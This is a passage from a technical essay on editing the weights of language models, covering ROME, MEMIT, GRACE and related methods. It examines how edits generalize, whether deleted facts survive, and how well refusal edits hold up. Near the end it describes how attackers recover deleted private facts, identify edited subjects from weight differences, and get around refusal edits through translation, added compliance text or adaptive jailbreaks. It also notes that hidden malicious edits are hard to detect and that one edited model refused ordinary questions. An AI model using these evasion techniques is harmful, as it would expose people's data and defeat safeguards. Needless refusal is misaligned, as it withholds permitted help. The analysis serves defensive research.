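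For n = 19, about one in a million pairs of random prompts are this close, and the bound is 2⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. This value of n is realistic. In a middle layer of Llama 3 8B, Sutton and colleagues calculated a bound of 0.0007 for Wikipedia text, which corresponds to an n of about 20, although features in this model have 4,096 entries. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) uses other definitions of intrinsic dimension and also finds low values, between 5 and 38.

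The value of n depends on how wide the gate is. At θ = 0.05, the detector accepts features within 18 degrees of τ, and the bound Sutton and colleagues calculated for CounterFact and zsRE prompts rose above 10% in most layers. The bound also covers only one edit. With 1,000 edits and n = 19, the separate bounds add up to 98%, so the theorem barely limits the chance that a random prompt will activate at least one of them.

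### Tests on three models

The measured rates were much lower. Sutton and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba 1.4B, which is not a transformer. They took 1,000 facts that the model got wrong from each of two datasets, CounterFact and zsRE, and made one edit at a time, in layers at various depths. In middle and later layers, almost no other prompt from the same dataset activated a detector. Early layers had more false activations, as their lower intrinsic dimension suggests, and the search for a suitable output vector also failed more often there.

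Jet-packs with 1,000 and 4,000 CounterFact edits gave similar results, except in the early layers of Mamba, where detectors often responded to the prompts of other edits. In a test with 10,000 edits in one middle or later layer of each model, at least 99.8% of the edits worked. Between 0.02% and 0.08% of the 10,877 remaining CounterFact prompts activated a detector, and no Wikipedia text did. The success rate is somewhat inflated because Sutton and colleagues left out edits for which the search had not found a working output vector.

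### Prompts that are not random

The theorem holds for any stored prompt, including one an adversary picked, but the prompts that might activate the edit must be random. Users' questions are not a random sample of Wikipedia, and some are much closer to an edit than others.

Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2024) found in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* that shared words can bring prompts closer together than shared meaning. For example, "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" often lies closer to "The twin city of Portsmouth is" than to its own paraphrase, "Pittsburgh is a twin city of". On CounterFact, the prompt about the wrong subject was closer than the paraphrase in 10% of cases for GPT-2 XL, 11% for Llama 2 7B and 46% for T5-small, measured in the second layer. In these cases, no radius around the stored key can include the paraphrase and exclude the other prompt.

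In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. The confusion persisted at every depth and was worst around the middle of the model, where Sutton and colleagues recommend placing edits. The two findings are compatible because random prompts can be far apart in a layer where prompts that share most of their words are still close together.

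The narrow gate that protects other prompts also excludes variants of the edited one. Sutton and colleagues wanted to change the answer to a single prompt, so they didn't measure generalization. But in another experiment, they stored prompts containing random typos, discarded any whose detector responded to the version without typos, and found that the remaining prompts rarely activated their detectors when given different typos. Reworded prompts are also unlikely to activate a detector. In Qwen2.5 7B, the keys for different wordings of one fact had cosines of about 0.9, far below 0.995, although those keys came from a different place in the network. The same selectivity makes a malicious edit hard to find by testing, because testers are unlikely to try the one prompt that activates it.

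GRACE has the same problem on larger models. Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues found that after 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 2 7B, GRACE left the answers to 99.7% of irrelevant prompts unchanged but gave the new answer to only 0.2% of paraphrases. Hartvigsen and colleagues got their encouraging results on rephrasings with T5, a much smaller model. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) and *PRISM Edit* (2026) also report that GRACE does poorly on paraphrases.

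In Yang and colleagues' comparison of editors on Llama 3 8B, GRACE had an efficacy of only 21.8% on the edited prompts themselves. This result is harder to explain, because a lookup should at least find the key it has just stored. Their test may have presented the prompts in a form that produced vectors different from the stored keys.

### Can a wider gate recognize paraphrases?

*HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) keeps GRACE's list of entries but matches them by direction instead of distance, on the grounds that a vector's length mostly reflects the wording of the prompt. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 zsRE edits, this change raised success on paraphrases from 0.07 to 0.33. Before looking for a match, *HoReN* also moves the incoming vector a tenth of the way toward a weighted average of the stored keys, with the most similar keys weighted most heavily. Adding this step raised success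 to 0.93.

The new step may account for less of the second gain than it appears to. If nearly all the weight falls on the right key, the step raises a vector's cosine from 0.82 to about 0.85. With a threshold of 0.85, this has the same effect as lowering the threshold to 0.82. Fang, Xie and Ran held the threshold fixed in this comparison, so we can't tell how well a lower threshold alone would have done. Their thresholds for Llama models, between 0.80 and 0.85, are far more permissive than the detector neuron's 0.995.

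They take only one such step because, as they prove, repeating the usual, undamped version draws every vector, related or not, toward the stored keys. Every vector would then match a stored key, and the benefit of the gate would be lost.

Their main comparison also includes AlphaEdit, a linear editor:

| 1,000 zsRE edits, Llama 3.1 8B | Edited question | Paraphrase | Unrelated question unchanged |
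|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| GRACE | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| HoReN | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

On zsRE, HoReN kept all three scores above 0.89 up to 50,000 edits, but zsRE's unrelated questions are easy to tell apart from the edits. On WikiBigEdit, where the test questions share subjects and relations with the edited facts, HoReN's success on paraphrases was about 0.76, and it left only 63% to 68% of the other answers unchanged. AlphaEdit left 17% to 27% unchanged. A gate wide enough for paraphrases therefore still lets in many related questions, though it can do less damage than a linear edit.

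Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues instead train a small network to map the vectors into a new space, where paraphrases lie close to the edit and prompts with merely similar words lie farther away. The gated adapter for ROME follows a similar idea. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 2 7B, their method succeeded on 90.6% of paraphrases and left 86.9% of irrelevant prompts unchanged. When they trained the network on other facts and then froze it, success on paraphrases fell to 81.8%. The method sets each edit's radius from the paraphrases used in training. Unseen paraphrases tend to lie farther from the edit than those, while unseen irrelevant prompts lie closer in, so a wider radius covers more paraphrases but also more irrelevant prompts.

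*One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) finds the same trade-off when it varies the threshold. Its method adds a second check, in which a small language model judges whether the question is a paraphrase of the stored one. The edit then depends on how reliable that model's judgment is.

A different kind of gate matches exact text. Some recent models look up a learned vector for each short run of tokens, or n-gram, in a large table. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei et al., 2026) edits only these table entries. It calculates the changes with a ridge formula much like MEMIT's, except that the key is a list of zeros and ones marking which n-grams are present. Prompts that share no edited n-gram have an overlap of exactly zero, so the edit leaves them all unchanged even though it is linear.

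Here too, an edit reaches a paraphrase only if the paraphrase matches something stored. *User as Engram* (2026) reports a test with only four facts, in which a fact written for one phrasing carried over to about half of the other phrasings, mainly those that ended in the same tokens. Writing the fact separately for all five test phrasings made all of them work, but left no unseen phrasing to test. Cai and colleagues have the model generate many phrasings of each fact before the edit, then write the change for all of them. On CounterFact, this gave 97.0% success on held-out paraphrases, while specificity fell only from 86.8% to 85.2%. A rewording that contains none of the edited n-grams still gets the old entries.

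## From a guarantee about one matrix to a claim about the model

The algebra of a closed-form edit can prove that the edited matrix returns v* at the edit key. To conclude that the model now holds that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, we need four more premises:

1. Whenever an answer depends on where the tower is, the model gets the location through the edited layer, at a key close to k*.
2. No other layer or attention path supplies "Paris" strongly enough to win.
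3. Later layers use v* as information about the tower's location, and not just as a push toward the word "Rome".
4. Keys stay where the editor measured them, even after edits to other layers.

The search for v* checks some of this, because it runs the whole model and adjusts v* to make "Rome" the likely answer. But it uses only one wording of the statement, with random text in front. For other questions, each premise needs its own evidence.

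### Questions that leave out the name

*But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines ROME edits, mostly in GPT-2. After the Eiffel Tower edit, the model gave directions past the Colosseum when asked how to get to the Eiffel Tower. But it still completed "The famous tower in Paris is called the" with "Eiffel Tower", and "The famous tower in Rome is called the" with "Colosseum".

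The last two prompts don't contain the tower's name, so no token in them produces a key close to k*, and the model's output is almost the same as it would be without the edit. In one sample, the model completed the Paris prompt with "Eiffel Tower" and then added that it was in Rome. Once "Tower" was in the text, that token produced a key close to k*, and the correction applied.

Edits failed in the same way when the prompt described a person instead of naming them. After an edit that changed Jeff Bezos's mother tongue to French, the model wrote that he was born in Paris and had a French wife, but it gave Spanish as the mother tongue of "the founder of Amazon". After an edit that made English the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux, the model still gave French for the lead actress of one of her films. These two examples are weaker evidence, because the model may not have identified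 the person from the description. Spanish is wrong for Bezos with or without the edit, and the model could have guessed French from the film's title.

The post concludes that an edit mostly attaches to the tokens of a name instead of a concept. For example, an edit to where cheese comes from left the answer for "fromage" unchanged. But edits to one cheese sometimes changed the answers for others, such as cheddar, feta and gouda. In a linear memory, an edit applies wherever the overlap is high, which usually means the same name but can include a different name with a similar key. The post tries only a handful of prompts and describes its results as finicky, but the failures it reports agree with the low overlaps that Yan and colleagues measured for renamed subjects in Llama 2.

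### Does a successful edit show where the fact was?

Meng and colleagues presented ROME as evidence that factual associations correspond to "localized, directly-editable computations". If so, an edit should work best in the layer that stores the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they located the important layers with causal tracing, the noise-and-restore test that Meng and colleagues used. They then made the edit separately in each of nine layers and scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved.

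For many facts, the traced effect peaked outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Edits in layer 6, ROME's usual choice, still worked, with an average score of 99%, and a fact's score was slightly negatively correlated with its traced effect (−0.13). Across all nine layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the traced effect raised this only to 94.8%.

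The 94.7% is less informative than it looks because ROME scored above 96% in every layer except the last. Most of the variation is therefore probably between the last layer and the rest, which left little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of connection when they scored paraphrases and neighboring subjects, and when they used other editing methods. In tasks closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact or forcing the right answer from a noisy name, tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation.

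Their explanation is that many layers could store a fact, and some happen to store it. An edit in one layer can override what five or ten other layers contribute. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the edited layer stored the old fact, and the model may still store that fact elsewhere.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) takes the criticism further. It reports a single attention head where the best edit made a model as truthful as fine-tuning the entire model did, even though the evidence for locating truthfulness in that head had not held up. If the best possible edit can succeed where a behavior isn't localized, a successful edit is weak evidence of localization.

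Location may matter more for removing the old answer than for producing the new one. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) agreed with Hase and colleagues that causal tracing is a poor guide. To locate facts about athletes, they instead trained simple classifiers to read a player's sport from the model's internal states, then picked the feed-forward layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose fastest. These layers add the sport to the athlete's representation, and later components only extract it for the answer.

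Guo and colleagues fine-tuned just those layers on 16 or 64 new facts in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. After these edits, the old answers were harder to recover with multiple-choice questions than after edits placed by causal tracing or edits to the whole model. The old answers also came back more slowly, or not at all, when they retrained the model on half of the old facts and tested it on the other half. The edits used gradient descent, so the results may not carry over to a closed-form edit in the same layers.

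More recent work leaves the value of localization unsettled. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) used corrections to AI agents' mistakes to compare ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning restricted to a located band of layers. It calls localized editing "neither miracle nor mirage". Two rules for predicting when localization would help failed on new model families.

### What happens to the old answer

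Since an edit adds a correction to the matrix without removing anything, the old answer could survive both in the edited layer and elsewhere. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does by setting some of the edited weights to zero. They trained one mask, which specifies the matrix entries to zero, on 3,000 separate ROME edits. The training rewarded masks that made the old answer more probable than the new one, removed at most about a tenth of the entries, and kept the model's other predictions close to the original. They then applied the same mask to 1,700 edits not used in training. For MEMIT, they trained the mask on one batch of 1,000 facts and tested it on another, masking only one of the edited layers.

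| | Weights removed | Old answer preferred, training edits | Old answer preferred, new edits | Original top prediction restored, new edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ROME | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ROME | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 66% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 78% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MEMIT | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MEMIT | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 60% |

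Before masking, the edited models preferred the old answer in at most 7.2% of cases. A mask can't contain the answers to facts it wasn't trained on, so the edited models must still have contained most of those answers.

Part of the effect could come from learning which answers are common for each relation, because the new edits used the same ten relations as the training edits. Holmov and colleagues therefore tested the ROME masks on ten other relations. The old answer won in 77% of cases on GPT-2 XL, close to the unedited model's rate of about 78% on CounterFact records. On Llama 3.2 it won in 59%, not far above the 50% expected from a model with no information about either answer. The evidence that the old answer survives the edit is therefore strong on GPT-2 XL, but on Llama 3.2 it comes mainly from the restored top predictions, which are hard to get right by chance.

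Holmov and colleagues also propose an explanation for how edits work, based on how much each part of the model contributed to an answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit raised the edited layer's contribution from 0.13 to 4.55. Attention in later layers then also contributed much more, while later feed-forward layers behaved much as before. The mask removed the increase in attention's contribution. They conclude that edits succeed through "overattention", which suppresses the old fact without erasing it.

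The suppression is well supported, but these measurements don't establish overattention. The edit acts at the subject's name and the answer appears at the end of the prompt, so attention has to carry the correction there. A large correction will therefore increase attention's contribution, even if the later layers don't attend to the name any more than before.

In GPT-2 XL, the mask must work largely by removing original weights, not just by subtracting the correction, because the edits had changed the masked entries by only about a tenth as much as the average entry. When Holmov and colleagues kept the mask in place during new edits, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. More than a third of the edits still succeeded without the masked weights, although they take the drop as proof that edits need those weights.

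### A new fact, or a push toward a word?

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that edits exploit shortcuts. They compare editing to an adversarial attack on an image classifier, where a little meaningless noise can change the label from "panda" to "gibbon". Both methods search for a small change that produces a chosen output, and nothing in either search favors a meaningful change. Editing optimizes for "English" after Darrieux's name but includes no examples where "English" would be wrong. Standard measures of editing success don't test for this problem, because they include no negated prompts about the edited subject. CounterFact's neighborhood prompts detect unwanted new answers, but only for other subjects.

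The analogy shows that shortcuts are possible, and the experiments test whether editors use them. Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits, in batches of 100, with each of nine methods on four datasets. They edited the model either with a statement ("The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English") or with its negation ("is not English"), then tested prompts ending in "is" and in "is not". A separate test asked the model to judge whether the new statement was true. The table shows how often MEMIT made Llama 3 8B produce the exact new answer, or accept the statement in the last column:

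| Dataset | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" | Statement judged true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 81.5% | 64.6% |
| zsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 83.5% | 64.4% |
| WikiCounterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 43.6% | 60.9% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 79.0% | 32.8% |

These failures are unsurprising given the theory of the edit. "Is" and "is not" come after the name, so both prompts receive the same correction. Only later layers can distinguish the prompts, and the search for v* does not require them to, because a vector that makes "English" likely after any wording meets its objective.

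The second column probably overstates the problem. "English" is a sensible way to finish "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" for a model that knows she spoke French, and Liu and colleagues give no results for unedited models on these prompts. They also write that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets, but on WikiCounterfact the methods produced the new answer after "is not" in only 4% to 8% of cases on Llama. Under the looser criterion, which requires the new answer to be more probable than the old one, MEMIT's figure there is 80%.

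The third column is more convincing. An edit with "is not English" provides no evidence that Darrieux's language is English, yet edits of this kind usually made the model produce the denied answer.

The fact-checking results are partial evidence that the edits do more than push the model toward "English", since that push alone wouldn't make it answer "true". Liu and colleagues excluded statements that the model had accepted both before and after the edit. In nearly two-thirds of the remaining cases, MEMIT turned a rejected CounterFact statement into an accepted one. On Qwen2.5 7B the rate was only 37.3%. Some of these changes may be side effects of making 2,000 edits. The EMMET method made Qwen accept 74.1% of MQuAKE statements, although it succeeded on only 38.2% of the edited prompts. Testing unrelated false statements would show whether such a model had simply become more willing to answer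 "true".

Edited facts are also stronger than learned ones. Holmov and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL gave the right answers an average probability of 4.5% before editing, and gave the new answers 86.6% after editing with ROME. Mentioning an edited subject can even change how the model completes a sentence about something else. In a project cited by the LessWrong post, a model edited to place the Louvre in Rome was given a remark about the Louvre, then the start of a sentence about where Barack Obama is from. It completed the sentence with "Rome".

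Slocum, Minder and Dumas (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, set a higher standard for saying that a model believes a new fact. The model should use the fact in related reasoning, such as rough numerical estimates several steps removed from it. The belief should survive direct challenges and the model's own scrutiny, and the model should represent the fact internally much as it represents genuine knowledge. Edits to specific model components failed this standard. Fine-tuning on many generated documents consistent with the fact often met it, except when the fact contradicted basic knowledge about the world. Changing a model's weights can therefore meet the standard. The documents present the fact in many contexts, whereas a search over one sentence uses only one.

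### Keys that move

The premise that keys stay stable is guaranteed for a given text if every edit goes into the same layer. Information passes only upward through the layers, so the edits cannot change the keys entering that layer. But MEMIT edits several layers, and each change in a lower layer affects the keys in the layers above.

In the two-dimensional example, an edit at (10, 1) has the match vector (0.05, 0.5). If a later edit in a lower layer shifts the subject's key to (10, 0), the subject receives only half of the first correction, even though the first edit is unchanged. The editor's statistics also become outdated, because the second-moment matrix and the preserved keys for a higher layer describe keys the model produced before the lower layers changed.

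Nishi and colleagues measured how much an edit can disturb the representations that later layers receive. They trained a small transformer on relations among 2,048 invented entities arranged in rings, and found the same rings in its internal states. They used ROME to change one entity's neighbor, and compared the distances between the representations of all pairs of entities before and after the edit. When the new answer was next to the old one on the ring, the change in these distances was 1.8 times their original size, and accuracy on other facts fell by about 2 points. When the new answer was two to four steps away, the change was more than 20 times the original size, and accuracy fell by more than 65 points.

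A two-layer model may be unusually fragile, since it has little room to keep facts apart, but a milder version of the effect also appeared in Llama 3 8B after 36 MEMIT edits to the order of the months. The model's ring-shaped internal representation of the months became more distorted as the new answers moved further from the correct ones, and its score on a reasoning test declined.

A masked diffusion model fills in the masked words of an answer over several steps, and later words can influence the subject's key, so the key can change while the model is writing a single answer. To edit Lionel Messi's team to "Inter Miami", Park and Jo first computed the edit with both answer words masked. Once the model has filled in one of them, the input no longer matches the one used to compute the edit. Edits with one-token answers worked well, but as answers got longer, success fell much more sharply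 than it did in ordinary language models. Including partly filled answers in the search for v* restored much of the lost performance.

### What the defenders of editing can claim

Edits reliably change behavior on standard tests. In *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026) made single ROME edits to facts from CounterFact. The new answer scored higher than the old one on every edited prompt. It also did so on 97.7% of paraphrases in GPT-2 XL and 99.8% in GPT-J. The median change in perplexity was about 0.01%, but 0.4% of the edits to GPT-2 XL made the model collapse.

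Caddeo and colleagues then followed each edit with a second one that targeted the old answer, and the old answer became the preferred one again in 99.9% of cases. This shows that an editor can switch the preferred answer back and forth, which is useful for correcting a mistaken update. It doesn't show that the model had kept the old answer, because the second edit supplies it.

CounterFact's paraphrases always keep the subject's exact name, so the theory leads us to expect a high overlap. The theory also explains why an edit doesn't apply to descriptions that omit the name, and why it applies equally to "is" and "is not". All of this can hold even if the model didn't store the fact in the edited matrix. The overlap equation is exact whatever training put into the matrix, as long as we read it as a description of what the edit adds.

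The results of Hase and colleagues are compatible with this more modest reading. The researchers argue that causal tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact, while editing depends on where a change has the most useful effect. Someone editing a model can therefore choose a layer without a theory of how the model stores facts. Park and Jo did this by testing edits in different layers and keeping the ones that worked best. But someone who wants to remove the old fact also has to find every other place from which the model can still retrieve it.

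## What a safety edit can promise

A safety edit is meant to delete a fact from a model, such as a private phone number, or to change a behavior, such as helping with fraud. It can use the same formula as an edit that makes a model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but someone may be searching for inputs on which the safety edit fails.

### Deleting a fact or changing a behavior

Deleting information means removing it from the weights, so even someone who downloads the model and inspects its hidden states should be unable to recover it. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, argue that developers should aim for deletion. A model trained to refuse questions about bioweapons may still contain the answers, and adversarial prompts can bring them out. People may also have a legal right to demand that a developer remove their personal data. A closed-form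 edit is poorly suited to deletion because it offsets the old association without erasing it and doesn't change copies in other layers.

The claim that an edit changes a behavior is weaker, because the model may keep the dangerous knowledge as long as it refuses to share it. But it is harder to decide where to make such an edit. For a fact, the last token of the subject's name supplies the edit key. Harmful requests share an intent rather than a subject, and that intent may be spread over several sentences. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) leaves ROME and MEMIT out of its comparison for this reason. To use the formula anyway, an editor has to pick a token to represent the harm.

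### A half-space of keys

Like an edit to a fact, a correction that makes refusal more likely works when the overlap u·k is above p_min = L/G. Here L is the lead of compliance over refusal, and G is how much refusal gains from the full correction.

For a fixed p_min, the keys that meet this condition form a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. In the two-dimensional example, u is (0.05, 0.5). If p_min is 0.4, the half-space contains the edit key (10, 1), its neighbor (10, 0) and the very different key (0, 2), but not (10, −1).

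Writing more edits into the same matrix moves the boundary but doesn't bend it. If Δ is the sum of all the edits and w measures how the layer's output affects the choice between refusing and complying, the gain at a key k is wᵀΔk. This is linear in k however many edits Δ contains, so the keys where the gain exceeds L still form a half-space. (Edits to several layers can produce a curved boundary, because the steps between layers are nonlinear.)

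A worst-case guarantee would require every harmful request to produce a key inside the half-space at some token. This condition is approximate, because later layers combine the corrections from all tokens. The edit formula can't establish that the condition holds, because its only inputs are the edit keys, the desired values and the average statistics in C, none of which describes the requests that other people will write.

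The half-space also has to exclude harmless requests, which may be impossible. If two harmful requests produce the keys (10, 1) and (10, −1), and a harmless one produces their average, (10, 0), then the harmless key's overlap is the average of the two harmful keys' overlaps. Any linear edit that catches both harmful requests therefore also catches the harmless one.

Success on a small sample is weak evidence that no such conflict exists. When the sampled keys are linearly independent, some u gives every harmful key an overlap of 1 and every harmless key an overlap of 0. Keys have thousands of entries, so a few hundred requests will usually be separable even if their labels are random. The edit has to be tested on requests that the editor did not use to find out whether the boundary reflects a real difference between harmful and harmless requests.

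An attacker can escape the edit by writing a request whose keys have a low overlap. Translation may be enough, since *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* reports that English edits barely reached the same facts in Urdu. An attacker can also add text that makes the model more likely to comply, which raises L. With G = 10, raising L from 4 to 8 raises p_min from 0.4 to 0.8, so a key with an overlap of 0.6 no longer triggers a refusal.

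### What a test without failures proves

Testing can supply some of what the algebra leaves out. If an edit fails on a fraction f of requests, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent random trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. After n trials without a failure, an evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. For 100 trials the bound is 3%, and for 1,000 it is 0.3%. Showing that an edit fails less than once in a million requests would take three million trials.

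This bound helps estimate how often ordinary users will see a failure. It is less reassuring about someone who keeps trying, because even rare failures turn up after enough attempts. It also doesn't cover requests from a different distribution, which an attacker produces by searching for failures. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) found that none of 12 published defenses against malicious prompts withstood strong adaptive attacks, which are designed to counter a particular defense.

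### Deleted facts that came back

Patil and colleagues tested deletion on facts that GPT-J answered correctly before editing, 587 from CounterFact and 454 from zsRE, all with one-token answers. They used ROME and MEMIT to delete one fact at a time, then gave an attacker 20 guesses. Allowing several guesses is realistic when the attacker can check them, as with a password, or act on all of them, as with a list of possible email addresses. Two of the attacks read the model's hidden states, and a third only rephrased the question and sampled answers.

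The usual way to delete a fact is to make the model give an empty reply. The study used the word "dummy" as that reply, and ROME achieved more than 99% of the possible increase in its probability by the standard measure. The table shows how often the attacks still recovered the CounterFact answers. It gives the more successful of the two attacks on hidden states.

| What the edit aimed for | ROME, hidden states | ROME, rephrasing | MEMIT, hidden states | MEMIT, rephrasing |
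|---|---|---|---|---|
| An empty reply | 37.7% | 29.0% | 72.6% | 49.3% |
| A low probability for the old answer | 25.4% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 34.1% |
| A false answer | 99.8% | 20.1% | 98.8% | 36.4% |
| No trace in the hidden states | 2.4% | 27.9% | 39.0% | 50.8% |
| A low probability across paraphrases too | 60.7% | 29.3% | 61.5% | 41.9% |

The third row shows the ordinary kind of edit, like the one that changes where the model places the Eiffel Tower. On CounterFact, the old answer was still among the attacker's 20 candidates almost every time after this edit. Some of these attacks might have succeeded without the model, since 20 guesses at someone's native language would often include the right one. But a single guess was enough in 18% of cases for ROME with the empty reply.

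Rephrasing recovered 29% of the answers after that edit, even though ROME edits usually carry over to paraphrases. If guesses were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of 1.7% per guess would produce this result, but 40 guesses would then recover about half of the answers. Patil and colleagues found that success leveled off at around 20 guesses, so the edit's failures are probably concentrated in particular facts. The edit was never close to working for those facts, which an average over all facts doesn't show.

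Each defense worked mainly against the attack it was built for. The edit that removed traces from the hidden states cut the success rate of attacks that use those traces on ROME to 2.4%, but rephrasing still succeeded 27.9% of the time. Adding paraphrases to the edit stopped attacks that used exactly those paraphrases but had no effect on attacks that used new ones. A more aggressive edit made rephrasing less successful but lowered accuracy on neighboring facts by 27.8 points, because it moved the boundary of the half-space far enough to include those facts along with more rewordings.

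MEMIT leaked more than ROME in every row except the third, where hidden states revealed nearly everything under both methods. Patil and colleagues suggest that spreading an edit over several layers may make it more vulnerable, or that MEMIT's edits may be weaker. The second explanation fits the algebra, since MEMIT makes only part of each correction even at the edit key.

### Updates that reveal what they hide

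An edit can also help an attacker find the secret. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo et al., 2026) shows that the difference between the weights before and after an edit contains information that identifies the edited subjects, because each match vector comes from a subject's key.

An attacker who has the weights from before and after editing, and a list of candidates that includes the right names, can identify most of the edited subjects. In tests on three models, with batches of 10 to 100 edits made with MEMIT or AlphaEdit, such an attacker identified between 93% and 100% of them. An attacker who saw only the two models' output probabilities did almost as well on small batches in some cases, but identified only 43% to 69% of the subjects in batches of 100 on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

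Once attackers know whose data the developer removed, they can query the original model, which still contains it. In tests with 100 MEMIT edits to CounterFact facts, the full attack recovered the original answer within 20 guesses in 74% to 81% of cases. The danger is greatest when a developer has already published the original weights and then releases a corrected version, because the correction narrows the search from all the facts in the model to a short list of names.

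Sun, Luo and colleagues also propose a camouflage defense that mixes the keys of unrelated subjects into the update while preserving the update's effect on the real edit keys. On Llama 3 8B, this moved the real subjects from an average rank of about 51 in the attacker's list to nearly 400, with little loss of efficacy. Stronger camouflage hid them better but cut AlphaEdit's efficacy to 46%. The defense hides the subjects' names from anyone analyzing the update, but the original model still contains the facts.

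### Editing one layer to refuse

Wang, Zhang and colleagues built a test set called SafeEdit from 540 harmful questions in nine categories and 48 attack prompts, which are texts meant to make a model answer such questions. Their editing method, DINM, finds the layer where the hidden states for a safe and an unsafe reply differ most, then adjusts that layer's second feed-forward matrix by gradient descent on a single example. ROME changes the same kind of matrix, but uses a formula. DINM also adds a sentence to every user request, telling the model to answer if the request is reasonable.

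The added sentence accounts for much of the effect. The table shows how often the models responded safely when both the question and the attack prompt differed from the ones used for editing.

| | Llama 2 7B Chat | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 21.2% | 48.7% |
| Added sentence only | 55.3% | 74.8% |
| Edit only | 52.2% | 60.6% |
| Edit and added sentence | 77.5% | 93.6% |

The edit used one example, and its effect evidently carried over to other questions. But the sentence alone did slightly better than the edit alone on Llama and much better on Mistral, and it requires no change to the weights. The edited models also tended to repeat themselves and sometimes refused ordinary questions. For example, when asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, they typically apologized and said they had no opinions.

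Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that DINM partly erases harmful content, whereas ordinary safety training steers the model around it. As evidence, they report that DINM reduced a measure of toxicity in the edited matrix by 2.72% while leaving the keys, the vectors that enter the matrix, unchanged. But an edit can't change the keys that enter its own layer, so they would be unchanged whether or not it erased anything. Only the 2.72% reduction therefore supports the claim, and they describe the mechanism as hypothetical.

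### EVA

*EVA* (Wang, Qiu et al., 2026) applies MEMIT's formula to refusal. GPT-4o picks out the word that makes a request harmful, such as "hack", and the editor averages the keys at that word over several generated sentences. A search then finds a value that makes the model reply "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that" while leaving its predictions on harmless text nearly unchanged. The editor writes all the resulting key-value pairs into several layers. Like MEMIT, EVA doesn't guarantee the desired value even at its own edit keys.

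The method assumes that every jailbreak, however disguised, refers to some recognizable harmful concept and that the model represents this concept in much the same way each time. This restates the coverage condition for a half-space. As evidence, the paper plots the keys of harmful words in two dimensions, and keys from different kinds of harm and different test sets overlap. The plots support the idea that harmful keys resemble each other. They are weak evidence that a boundary exists, because that also depends on where harmless keys lie, and a two-dimensional plot can hide most of the structure of a space with thousands of dimensions. *DELMAN* (2025), the earlier text-only version of the method, suggests looking for a set of 20 to 30 tokens that would cover the majority of harmful scenarios. That is a reasonable target for reducing harm, but it could still leave many scenarios for an adversary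 to exploit.

The tests combined four sets of harmful requests with three automated attacks, one using gradients, one using a genetic algorithm to evolve prompts, and one using another language model to revise them. Wang, Qiu and colleagues first used attack prompts generated against the unedited model, then reran the attacks against the edited one. The table gives the average share of requests on which the attack succeeded.

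| | Before editing | Edited, old attack prompts | Edited, new attack prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 82.1% | 6.8% | 11.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.3% | 8.9% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.4% | 1.2% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.4% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 23.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The reductions are large, and most of them survived the second test. But a test with old prompts can be very misleading, as the Qwen2.5 results show. On one set of 100 requests, two of the attacks had no successes with the old prompts, which would support a bound of 3% on the failure rate. When the same attacks ran against the edited model, they succeeded on 22% and 23% of the requests.

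Even the second test is fairly mild. The researchers ran the attacks with the same settings they had used on the original model and didn't redesign them to exploit how EVA works. The near-zero rates for the two Llama models are encouraging, but they don't show what an attacker who knew about the edit could achieve.

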